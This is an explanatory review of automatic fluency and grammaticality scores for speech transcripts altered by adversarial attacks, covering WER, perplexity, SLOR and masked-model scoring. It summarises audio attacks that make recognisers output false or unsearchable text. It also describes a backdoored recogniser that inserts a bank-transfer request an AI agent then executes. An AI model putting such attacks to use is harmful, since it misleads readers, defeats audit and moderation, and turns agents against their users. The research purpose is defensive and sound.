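# Automatic measures of fluency in attacked speech transcripts: grammaticality scores and their limits

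## Attacks on speech recognisers and the transcripts they produce

A speech recogniser is a program that converts a recording of spoken language into a written transcript. Voice assistants, call centres, hospitals and courts use recognisers, and often nobody compares the transcript with the recording.

Small, deliberate changes to a recording can make a speech recogniser output words the speaker never said. The resulting text, called an attacked transcript, may be gibberish or a well-formed sentence. These differ in fluency, which is how much a text reads like something a competent speaker would produce, regardless of what was said. Automatic fluency scores are meant to measure this without human raters. They are needed because word error rate, the standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes, does not measure fluency.

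### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. It cuts the list into short slices called frames and works out which frequencies each one contains. A neural network called an encoder then turns the frames into representations, which are sets of numbers describing the sound at each moment. Recognisers differ in how they turn these representations into words.

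HuBERT and wav2vec2 are encoder-only recognisers. For every frame, the model assigns a probability to each letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. The program then picks a likely symbol for each frame, merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), for an older recogniser called DeepSpeech. The probability of a sequence of symbols is the product of the frame probabilities, so the letter chosen for one frame does not affect the choice for the next. The encoder uses neighbouring sound and can learn some regularities of the language from it, but nothing in the final step prevents non-words in the transcript.

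Whisper, which OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of speech, adds a decoder. This second network writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Each choice depends on the sound and also on the tokens already written. For audio x and tokens w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, x)

Whisper's transcripts are fluent largely because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones. Newer recognisers go further by attaching a full language model to the speech encoder, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as the model that most production systems still run.

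### When expectations override the sound

People also understand speech partly from what they hear and partly from what they expect, as the linguist Mark Liberman explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hearing isn’t always believing with ‘mondegreens’*. A listener who catches something like "eesees" may hear "Reese's" in a conversation about candy and "species" in one about ecology.

A decoder learns similar expectations from its training text and relies on them more when the sound is weak. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the decoder can give fluent text a high probability even when there is no speech. The extreme result is hallucination, a fluent transcript with no basis in the audio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 99.97% for Whisper-large-v3 and 13.52% for a CTC recogniser on clips of non-speech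 sound.

*MondegreensEval* (Kang, 2026) was designed to isolate the effect of expectation on speech recognisers when speech is present. A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that still makes sense, such as "kiss this guy" for the lyric "kiss the sky". The benchmark holds 190 pairs of phrases: 114 from song lyrics, 41 from conversation and 35 from prayers. The two phrases in a pair never sound identical, so the recording always contains evidence for the right answer. Kang had a synthetic voice read both phrases of every pair, then added white noise at several levels. Recordings of the unfamiliar phrase reveal the effect, because a recogniser that relies on expectation will write the familiar phrase instead.

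Kang measures this in two ways. The Mondegreen Confusion Rate is the share of such recordings for which the output is closer in spelling to the familiar phrase than to the spoken one. Outputs too garbled to resemble the familiar phrase do not count. For the log-probability bias score, Kang feeds both phrases through the decoder instead of letting it transcribe freely, then subtracts the log-probability of the spoken phrase from that of the familiar one. In Kang's illustration, the familiar "kiss the sky" gets −12.4 and the spoken "kiss this guy" gets −21.8, a bias of +9.4. With natural logarithms, the wrong phrase is about 12,000 times as probable as the right one.

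| Recogniser, largest Whisper first | Pairs biased towards the familiar phrase, clean audio (%) | Confusion rate, clean audio (%) | Confusion rate, noise at 5 dB (%) | Confusion rate, noise at −5 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 76 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Whisper-medium | 80 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Whisper-small | 76 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| Whisper-base | not measured | 8.4 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
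| Whisper-tiny | 72 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| wav2vec2 (CTC) | not measured | 4.7 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

At −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, Whisper-medium writes the familiar phrase, a fluent error, for one recording in five. The 0.5% rate for wav2vec2 does not show that it is accurate, because its output at that level is garbled and garbled text cannot count as a confusion.

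The evidence that the decoder causes the confusions is weaker at 5 dB, where wav2vec2 confused more phrases than Whisper-large-v3 did. Some confusions evidently come from poor recognition of the sound. The two measures are also hard to reconcile, since a recogniser that favours the familiar phrase in three quarters of pairs might be expected to write it more often than one time in twelve. The confusion rate is the firmer evidence because it counts actual output. It also fits the pattern expected from Kang's account, since confusions cluster in pairs that sound alike and stay below 5% in the less similar groups, which include 74 pairs that Kang classes as dissimilar.

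Model size may matter too. Larger recognisers make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to spot because the output is more coherent. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, set recognisers of seven sizes to transcribe English and gave them speech in other languages. Thirteen volunteers rated the coherence of the output from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9 for the smallest model, with 0.25 billion parameters, and 4.8 for the one with 9 billion. Scores generally rose with size, but unevenly, as the second-smallest model scored 4.1, above the next three.

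Neither experiment involved an attacker, who would choose the disturbance. White noise is random, and Kang acknowledges that it is a simplified stand-in for real conditions.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a typical attack, the attacker computes a quiet disturbance, called a perturbation, and adds it to the recording. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants the recogniser to output a specific text, and untargeted if any transcription error is enough.

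Early researchers cared mostly about targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech produce the chosen phrase in every trial, counting only exact matches as successes. They thought untargeted errors were usually uninteresting, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, still considered untargeted errors less of a concern than targeted ones.

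That judgement now looks wrong. An attacker may only want to make speech unreliable as a record, which, according to *TransferBreaker* (2026), could defeat moderation, keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring. Untargeted attacks have also become more practical. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, disturbed speech as it was being spoken and raised the word error rate of wav2vec2 from about 2% to 35.6%. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, degraded nine recognisers, including commercial ones whose inner workings they could not see. Another attack, described in *GhostPrefix* (2026), makes Whisper translate when its user has asked for a transcription.

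The transcripts vary a great deal. The examples below come from *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018). They are dated, since the recognisers were DeepSpeech and Kaldi, both older than Whisper.

| Attack | What the speaker said | Attacked transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | the one you are blocking | the money of locking |
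| Untargeted | never mind about that | no i about that |
| Untargeted | what's your name he asked | one of late ask |
| Targeted at "all of these" | follow the instruction here | all of these shapes |
| Targeted at "that I love you" | do you know what | I love |

Most of the untargeted results are real words in an order that forms no sentence. A successful targeted attack produces a transcript as fluent as the phrase the attacker chose, but one that falls short can leave wrong words in the transcript. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants "Transfer $1000 from my account" and gets a request to transfer "sand".

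Current recognisers can produce smoother transcripts under attack. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the speaker talks about enjoying a snack and not wanting to share it, but the attacked transcript from Alibaba's Qwen3 recogniser begins "i remember we are going to coast beach in lantau".

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the reference, the correct text of what the speaker said. A program aligns the two texts so as to need the fewest corrections, then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

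WER = (S + D + I) / N

For "the one you are blocking", the transcript "the money of locking" keeps one word, substitutes three and drops one. That is four errors over five words, a word error rate of 80%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can add any number of words. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attack made Whisper repeat "have fun watching people?" three times at the end of an already wrong transcript. The original sentence had only ten words, and the rate was above 200%.

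The reference "never mind about that" has four words. The attacked transcript "no i about that" replaces the first two, so its WER is 2/4, or 50%. An invented transcript, "he knows about that", replaces the same two words and so has the same WER. Readers would see that "no i about that" is not a sentence, but they could easily miss the error in "he knows about that" if it appeared in a witness statement.

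Real transcripts can also have the same error rate. Zhang and colleagues used the sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Ordinary noise led Whisper to write "blooming" for "roaming", and an attack led it to write "he" for "she". Each transcript has one error in ten words. A careful reader might question "blooming endlessly around the park", but has no reason to question who wants to go home. In another example, two attacked transcripts of the same 25-word reference both have an error rate of 28%. One contains the non-word "romanticostics", and the other ends with "i have not looked into the tree already".

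WER does not measure whether a transcript forms a sentence, whichever text the transcript is compared with. Joshi and colleagues calculate it against the reference, to see how much of the speech the attack destroyed, and against the attacker's target, to see how much of the chosen phrase came through. In one strong attack on an undefended recogniser, WER was 97.8% against the reference and 40.7% against the target, so almost nothing of the original speech survived and a good part of the target was missing.

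### Who is affected by a fluent error

Readers who never hear the audio are the most exposed to fluent errors, because garbled text would at least give them a reason to check the recording. Kang makes the same point about high-stakes settings, where a fluent substitution is harder to flag than an obvious fabrication. Such substitutions can also happen without an attacker. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) shows a legal recording in which Whisper transcribed a spoken page reference as "How much is the tail?"

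A program that acts on a transcript has even less information for detecting an error. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a recogniser that adds a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to one speaker's transcripts, which then go to an AI agent as the user's instructions. In another scenario, the recogniser reverses the speaker's meaning by inserting or removing "not" wherever the result is grammatical. The attacker tampers with the recogniser's training rather than the audio, so these are not attacked transcripts in the sense used here. The downstream danger is the same, though, because an agent can carry out a false instruction if it is well formed but can do little with word salad.

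Filters that flag odd text can catch "one of late ask" but tend to let a fluent falsehood through. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found that text-based detectors of hallucinated transcripts did worse without a reference transcript, and a filter in everyday use has none. A keyword search, by contrast, fails if the word is gone, whether or not the replacement is fluent. Fluency affects only the chance that somebody notices.

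### Natural audio and fluent text

Most attack papers judge whether an attack is noticeable by measuring the audio rather than the transcript. They usually report the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the perturbation. Xie and colleagues held this ratio to 20 decibels, meaning that the speech had 100 times the power of the perturbation. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) uses the same ratio to judge how hard its attacks are to hear.

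Some researchers play attacked audio to people. In a study by Khare and colleagues, 27 participants could tell original from attacked recordings half the time, no better than guessing. When asked whether attacked samples had been altered, 73% said they sounded natural. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), people transcribed attacked audio with a WER of 5.47%, although the same audio caused substantial errors in recognisers.

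These are good reasons to believe that a listener would miss the attack, but they don't show whether a reader of the transcript would notice it. A recording that sounds natural can yield either "no i about that" or a well-formed sentence, and a crude, noisy attack that any listener would catch may still produce fluent text. Zhang and colleagues scored the audio by signal-to-noise ratio and listeners' ratings, but scored the transcripts only by WER. The only way to judge how fluent their attacked transcripts were is to read the few printed examples.

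## Fluency, grammaticality, plausibility and faithfulness

A transcript can go wrong in largely unrelated ways. Grammaticality is whether a text follows the rules of the language, whatever it means. Fluency is how much the text reads like the words of a competent speaker. Plausibility is whether someone would be likely to say such a thing in the setting where the text appears. Faithfulness is whether the transcript matches what the speaker said.

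A reader can judge grammaticality and fluency from the words alone, but needs some knowledge of the setting to judge plausibility, and the recording or a reliable record of it to judge faithfulness.

### Sentences that separate the properties

The linguist Noam Chomsky devised "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the 1950s as a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, describe how English speakers say it with normal intonation and remember it after hearing it once or twice. The reversed string, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", is just as meaningless, but speakers read it out like a list and have trouble recalling it.

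People often speak ungrammatically in everyday conversation. Someone who says "I was going to, we left before lunch", for example, has started one sentence and finished another. Linguists attribute such interruptions to performance (the circumstances of speaking) rather than competence (the speaker's knowledge of the language). In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) explain the distinction with a speaker who breaks off because of a distraction. A word-for-word transcript keeps the false start, while a recogniser that tidies it up produces a more grammatical but less literal transcript.

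A transcript can be grammatical but implausible in its setting. *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (Meripo and Konam, 2022) gives an example from a medical conversation. The speaker said "Keep her on the symbicort for a while", referring to an asthma medicine, and the recogniser transcribed "symbicort" as "civil court". The resulting sentence might be plausible in a conversation about a judge's career.

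The most dangerous errors are fluent, plausible and false, and losing a "not" can cause one. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far a transcript distorts the situation described, has an example in which a traveller chooses a flight "because I am not worried about the price". Without "not", this is still a normal thing for a traveller to say. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) has a medical example, in which "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding".

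| Text and circumstances | Grammatical | Fluent | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", transcribed correctly from a linguistics lecture | yes | in form only | only in that setting | yes |
| "I was going to, we left before lunch", transcribed word for word | no | yes, as speech | yes | yes |
| "Keep her on the civil court for a while", in a clinic | yes | yes | no | no |
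| "I am worried about the price", where the speaker said "not worried" | yes | yes | yes | no |

The surrounding text sometimes shows that a sentence is false. In another example from *SITAR*, a traveller has decided not to take the 9:40 flight and asks for "the earlier one", at 8:15. If the recogniser drops "not", the traveller seems to choose the 9:40 and then ask for the other flight. An attentive reader could notice the contradiction, but a program that scores one sentence at a time could not.

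### Is acceptability a matter of degree?

Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they ask people how acceptable a sentence sounds and infer the rules from the answers. But people also give a sentence a lower rating when it is implausible or hard to follow, so their ratings never measure grammar alone. Any automatic score fitted to such ratings therefore also reflects how plausible and easy to follow a sentence is.

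Lau and colleagues set out to show that acceptability is a matter of degree, whereas a traditional grammar treats a sentence as either well formed or not. They took sentences from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to put them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. They then asked people online how natural the sentences sounded, 2,500 in all including the originals. One original, which ends "their firepower was deadly", averaged 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4. The version that had gone through Spanish scored 3.00, the Norwegian one 2.40 and the Chinese one 1.79. The Japanese one, which ends "firepower they were fatal", scored 1.18.

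These averages could arise even if each person thought in terms of yes and no. Lau and colleagues therefore compared individuals' ratings of sentences on a sliding scale with ratings of how even or odd a number is and how fat or thin a person in a picture is. People rarely chose the middle of the scale for numbers, but often did for bodies and sentences.

Machine translation also garbles meaning, which could account for some of the middling scores. To rule this out, Lau and colleagues repeated the test with examples from a syntax textbook, after removing those that five trained annotators had marked as odd in meaning. Ratings of the remaining 133 sentences were still spread out, and ordinary readers found some of the textbook's "ungrammatical" sentences very natural. The annotators agreed poorly about which meanings were odd (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests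 that plausibility is hard to score reliably.

Lau and colleagues concede that graded ratings do not prove that grammar itself is graded. A yes-or-no grammar could produce the same ratings if memory, attention and meaning also affect people's answers. Whether grammar is graded is still an open question, but it matters little for transcripts, because a fluency score is supposed to predict how readers will react to a text, and their reactions come in degrees.

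### Can probability stand for acceptability?

The second half of the dispute matters more here, because the most common fluency scores are calculated from the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Raw probability is a poor measure of grammaticality because rare words and sentence length also lower it. "I saw a yak" is as acceptable as "I saw a cat", but much less probable. A fixed cut-off would also limit the number of grammatical sentences. If only sentences with a probability above 0.01 counted as grammatical, a language could have at most 100 of them, because the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1.

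Lau and colleagues proposed correcting for length and word frequency. One such correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P₁(s)] / |s|

Here P(s) is the model's probability for sentence s, P₁(s) is the product of the frequencies of the words in s, and |s| is the sentence's length. A rare word such as "yak" lowers both P(s) and P₁(s), so most of its effect cancels out. On the translated sentences, the corrected probabilities had a correlation with human ratings of 0.41 for a trigram model, which looks at three words at a time, and 0.53 for a neural network.

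Chomsky had argued that probability could not explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" sounds better than its reverse, since nobody would ever say either. Sprouse and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of Lau's approach, admit that the argument fails for those two strings: a trigram model makes the reversed one about 38 times less probable. They went on to test all 120 orderings of the five words. People compared every possible pair, 7,140 in all, and SLOR accounted for only 10% to 20% of the variation in the resulting ranking. (Three orderings beat Chomsky's own, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".)

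Sprouse and colleagues also compared probability with the judgements of linguists. For example sentences from a linguistics journal and from the syntax textbook, they measured how much of the variation in ordinary people's ratings a grammatical-or-not label could explain. The linguists' labels explained 61% for the journal and 75% for the textbook, while labels derived from SLOR explained 14% to 18% for the journal and 26% to 29% for the textbook. The comparison favours the linguists because their labels were judgements of acceptability to begin with. The language models were also tiny by present standards, trained on only 100 million words.

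Bigger models have not settled the matter. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, tested Llama-3-70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, and offer an explanation of why probability and grammaticality keep coming apart. In their account, a speaker has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages and both values of g:

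P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The last term is the probability of the message, which can affect a sentence's probability more than grammaticality does. GPT-2, an older language model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people mostly talk about one moon.

Hu and colleagues predicted and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are about different things. They measured separation by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5, and neither raw probability nor any correction, including SLOR, exceeded 0.75. The models did better on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences with nearly the same message and one grammatical difference. They scored the grammatical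 sentence higher in about 80% of these pairs.

Leivada and colleagues objected that a competent speaker can recognise a bad sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply that a good language model must also reflect what people tend to talk about, so its probabilities cannot be expected to sort isolated sentences by grammar. This reply defends the claim that language models know grammar, but it does not support using their probabilities to score isolated sentences, which is what transcripts usually require.

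Comparing an attacked transcript with the clean transcript of the same audio does not solve the problem, because the two are rarely a minimal pair. A successful attack usually changes the message, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of the snack and the beach in Lantau. A language model might well give the new message a lower probability even if its grammar were perfect.

### Whether a reader suspects tampering

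An attacker who wants a false text to pass must keep readers from suspecting that anyone has altered it. Morris and colleagues named this requirement non-suspicion in 2020 and listed it separately from grammaticality. They were writing about attacks on text, in which someone changes a few words or letters, for example in a film review, so that a program misclassifies it.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had people rate how suspicious a text seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. They ran four such attacks on film reviews and showed people original and altered sentences one at a time, never two versions of the same sentence. A rating of 1 meant the reader was very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it, and a 5 meant the reader was very confident of the opposite.

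| Version of the review | Mean suspicion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Alzantot (swaps in synonyms) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler (swaps in synonyms) | 2.24 |
| Pruthi (changes letters) | 2.55 |
| BAE (swaps in words chosen by a language model) | 2.68 |

Using predictable words evidently does not guarantee that a text will look unaltered. BAE picks replacements to which a language model assigns high probability in context, yet its sentences aroused the most suspicion, though not significantly more than Pruthi's.

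Suspicion and grammaticality also differ in individual cases. One attack changed "graced with" to "gaced with", which is not English, but Tonni and colleagues remark that a reader may take it for a typing mistake. In the data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review, possibly because it contained unusual words such as "tearjerker" and "brogue".

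Readers' expectations also affect how suspicious they find a sentence. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences were altered, the average suspicion score for untouched reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same as the average for altered reviews in the first survey. Three readers gave the same score to only 43 of 315 sentences. A program can therefore predict suspicion from the text only on average, and only for readers with similar expectations.

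An altered text's similarity to the original has little effect on how suspicious it seems to someone who never sees the original. Standard measures of word overlap between the original and altered reviews had correlations of only about −0.06 with suspicion. In a second study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people both versions side by side and asked how close they were, from 1 for very close to 5 for very different. Sentences in which the attack had changed a name averaged 3.12, against 2.82 overall. In one of them, cables imported "from the us and china" became "from the us and porcelain". Judging closeness side by side is different from judging whether a text seems suspicious, and readers of an attacked transcript can rarely make that comparison.

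### Fluent inputs and fluent outputs

In a text attack, the attacker alters the input text, which must mislead a program while keeping its meaning for human readers. A grammar score shows whether the altered text still passes as normal writing, and a low score counts against the attack.

In an attack on a speech recogniser, the text is the output, and any disguise is in the audio. The attacker may not care whether the transcript is fluent, and an untargeted attack is meant to change the meaning. A grammar score therefore measures how grammatical the recogniser's mistake is. This depends partly on the recogniser, because a decoder's predictions can override the audio, as Kang found. Atwany and colleagues report that adversarial noise and ordinary disturbances, such as white noise and pitch changes, both raised hallucination rates across more than 20 recognisers.

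The same score can therefore indicate success for one attack and failure for another. Word salad is a failure for someone trying to slip a review past a filter, but a complete success for someone trying to make a recording unsearchable. The same is true of measures of similarity in meaning, since a text attacker wants a high score against the original and an untargeted speech attacker wants a low one.

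Suspicion is also hard to measure in the same way for transcripts, because the film-review surveys asked whether a computer had altered a human's text, and everyone knows that a computer produced an automatic transcript. It would be more useful to ask readers whether a passage looks wrong enough to justify checking the recording. A misspelling that seems human in a review would look like a machine error in a transcript, while an odd phrase might pass as something the speaker said.

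### Scores with and without a reference

Word error rate is a reference-based score. Perplexity, grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers are reference-free and normally take only the transcript as input. They therefore take little effort to run and work on recordings that nobody has transcribed by hand, but they cannot establish whether the transcript is faithful to the speech.

Suppose one speaker says "I am worried about the price" and another says "I am not worried about the price", and a recogniser writes "I am worried about the price" for both. The first transcript is faithful and the second is not, but a program that scores only the text must give both the same score, however good its language model is. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as one possible result of a failure of grounding, in which the audio no longer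 guides the transcript adequately. Grounding is a relation between text and sound, so it cannot be measured from the text alone.

People seldom string words together at random, so a very low text score is a good reason to suspect a transcription error, provided that the recording has few false starts. A high score is much weaker evidence that the transcript is correct, because fluent errors get high scores too.

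Faithfulness can be checked against a reference transcript, but the common measures are crude. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of current recognisers' output with hallucinations marked by people, contains hallucinated transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. The error rates of hallucinated and clean transcripts overlap widely. Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians whether the errors in 298 patient utterances would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and various other reference-based measures, including some meant to capture meaning, tracked the clinicians' judgements poorly.

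Faithfulness is easiest to judge when a recording contains no speech. The reference is empty, so any words in the transcript must be unfounded, as *AURA* (2026) notes. For recordings of speech, a person has to write the reference and may make mistakes. The speech company Hume AI tested 11 recognisers and found that several of the highest-scoring ones reproduced the reference transcripts of well-known test sets even where the audio contradicted them, so a transcript can match its reference perfectly and still be unfaithful.

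Some reference-free methods avoid the limits of text by checking the transcript against the audio. *Read What You Hear* uses a text-to-speech model to calculate how likely the recorded speech would be if the transcript were right. Meripo and Konam trained a classifier on pairs of audio segments and transcripts to decide whether the two match. It was wrong about 26% of the time on errors in general and 23% on errors in medical terms, compared with about half the time for guessing. A version that used the recogniser's confidence instead of the audio did somewhat worse, at 30% and 27%.

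These methods can in principle detect a missing "not", which no score of the text alone can do reliably. Deliberate attacks are a harder test because the checker processes the same altered recording as the recogniser, so a disturbance that causes recognition errors might also make the checker fail. Meripo and Konam built their classifiers on wav2vec2 and HuBERT, and the attack by Xie and colleagues causes wav2vec2 to make transcription errors.

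## Language-model perplexity as a fluency score

Perplexity measures how well a language model can predict a text. Researchers use it as a fluency score on the assumption that a model trained on large amounts of competent writing will assign high probabilities to fluent text and low ones to gibberish. The method needs only the transcript and a language model to supply the probabilities. This language model is called the scoring model and is separate from the recogniser under test. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a common choice.

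### From token probabilities to perplexity

A scoring model such as GPT-2 processes a transcript from left to right. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of the whole transcript, P(t₁ … t_N), is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that actually occur. Whisper's decoder works the same way, except that its probabilities also depend on the audio.

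Every extra token makes the product smaller, so long texts would almost always look worse than short ones. Taking the Nth root corrects for this by giving the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean:

PPL = P(t₁ … t_N)^(−1/N)

In practice, programs add up logarithms, because the product of several hundred small probabilities can be too close to zero for a computer to store. The result is the same:

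PPL = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options.

The following example uses invented probabilities for two texts, a normal five-token sentence and one word written five times.

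| Text | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentence | 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.000025 | 8.3 |
| Five-token loop | 0.001, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.0000432 | 7.5 |

For the normal sentence, 1 divided by 0.000025 is 40,000, and the fifth root of that gives a perplexity of about 8.3. The loop begins with an unlikely word, but after two or three copies, another copy becomes the most likely continuation. The high probabilities at the end outweigh the low one at the start, so the loop has the lower perplexity and scores as more fluent. Five more copies, at a probability of 0.9 each, would lower its perplexity to 2.9.

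### Choices that change the number

The first token is awkward to score because no text precedes it. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) scores texts of 1,024 tokens from the second token. Leaving out the first token hardly changes the perplexity of such long texts, but it can greatly change that of a short transcript. In the example above, it lowers the sentence's perplexity only from 8.3 to 8.0, but the loop's from 7.5 to 2.2.

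Perplexity also depends on whether the sentence's total log-probability is divided by the number of tokens or the number of words. Language models split uncommon words into several tokens. If the five tokens of the normal sentence made up four words, dividing by four would raise its perplexity from 8.3 to 14.1. Models also split words differently, so their per-token values are on different scales. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, suggest dividing by the number of words to reduce this problem.

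The choice of scoring model matters even more. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing perplexities directly across models or datasets, because the values depend heavily on each model's training data. Larger models also tended to give lower values. In *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding signatures in generated text, the recent model Gemma 4 31B gave ordinary machine-written passages a median perplexity of 4.2. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026), GPT-2-large gave human-written web text a perplexity of 17.1. The texts differ as well as the models, so the gap has more than one cause. Still, a fixed cut-off, such as the 200 used in some tests for hallucinated speech, means little unless the scoring model is named.

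There are two ways to average perplexity over a set of transcripts. We can compute it for each transcript and take the mean, or pool all the tokens and compute a single value. If a two-token transcript has a perplexity of 1,000 and a 98-token transcript has a perplexity of 20, the mean is 510 but the pooled value is 21.6, because the short transcript contributes only two of the 100 tokens. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* takes the mean, while Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RangeSWA*, pool the tokens when they score a long text in blocks. An attack that turns a few transcripts into short gibberish could therefore look severe if we take the mean but harmless if we pool the tokens.

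### Masked language models

GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn instead to fill in blanks, using the words on both sides. They do not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so Salazar and colleagues compute a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. A program hides one token at a time, records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results:

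PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

A sentence of 20 tokens takes 20 passes through the model. For a set of sentences with N tokens in all, the counterpart of perplexity is the pseudo-perplexity:

PPPL = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ PLL(W) ]

Salazar and colleagues tested the score on the output of an older speech recogniser. The recogniser listed its 100 best transcripts of each recording, and a program chose one by combining the recogniser's score with a language model's. On clear audiobook recordings, the recogniser alone had a word error rate of 7.26%. Using GPT-2 lowered the rate to 5.30%, and using RoBERTa instead lowered it to 5.05%. On harder recordings, the rate fell from 20.37% to 17.26% with GPT-2 and 16.79% with RoBERTa.

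The other test used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 82.6% of pairs, and the best masked model did so in 86.5%. People chose the acceptable sentence 88.6% of the time.

Both tests involve choosing between closely related texts, which is easier than grading a single transcript, as Hu and colleagues found for ordinary sentence probabilities. These results therefore do not show that the pseudo-log-likelihood works as a stand-alone fluency score.

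The method also gives inflated scores to words outside the model's vocabulary, which the model splits into pieces, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. If a model splits "symbicort" into "sym", "bic" and "ort", for example, hiding only "bic" leaves the other two pieces visible, so "bic" is easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova hide the target piece together with any later pieces of the same word, which works better than the original method.

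### Correcting for word frequency

SLOR, the correction for length and word frequency that Lau and colleagues used to predict acceptability ratings, can also be written in terms of perplexity. If PPL₁ is the perplexity that the text would have for a model that knew only how common each word is, and both models use the same tokens, then:

SLOR(S) = ln(PPL₁ / PPL)

SLOR therefore measures how much easier the words are to predict in context than from their frequencies alone. Higher is better.

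Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested several scores on 2,955 sentences that four programs had shortened. People had rated the shortened sentences for fluency from 1 to 3. The correlation with these ratings was 0.454 for SLOR, 0.403 for average log-probability per word, and 0.325 for perplexity (ignoring the sign, since lower perplexity is better). The last two scores contain the same information, because perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability. Perplexity probably did worse because a few huge values dominate an ordinary correlation, so it is better to take its logarithm before correlating it with anything.

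None of these correlations is high, partly because the raters agreed poorly with each other. Within the output of any one program, SLOR's correlation with the ratings was only 0.26 to 0.36, which is the more relevant range for comparing transcripts from a single recogniser.

Later evidence on SLOR is mixed. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did not perform well with the models tested. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that the best score for a later generation of models was PenLP, which corrects for length but not word frequency.

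### Short transcripts

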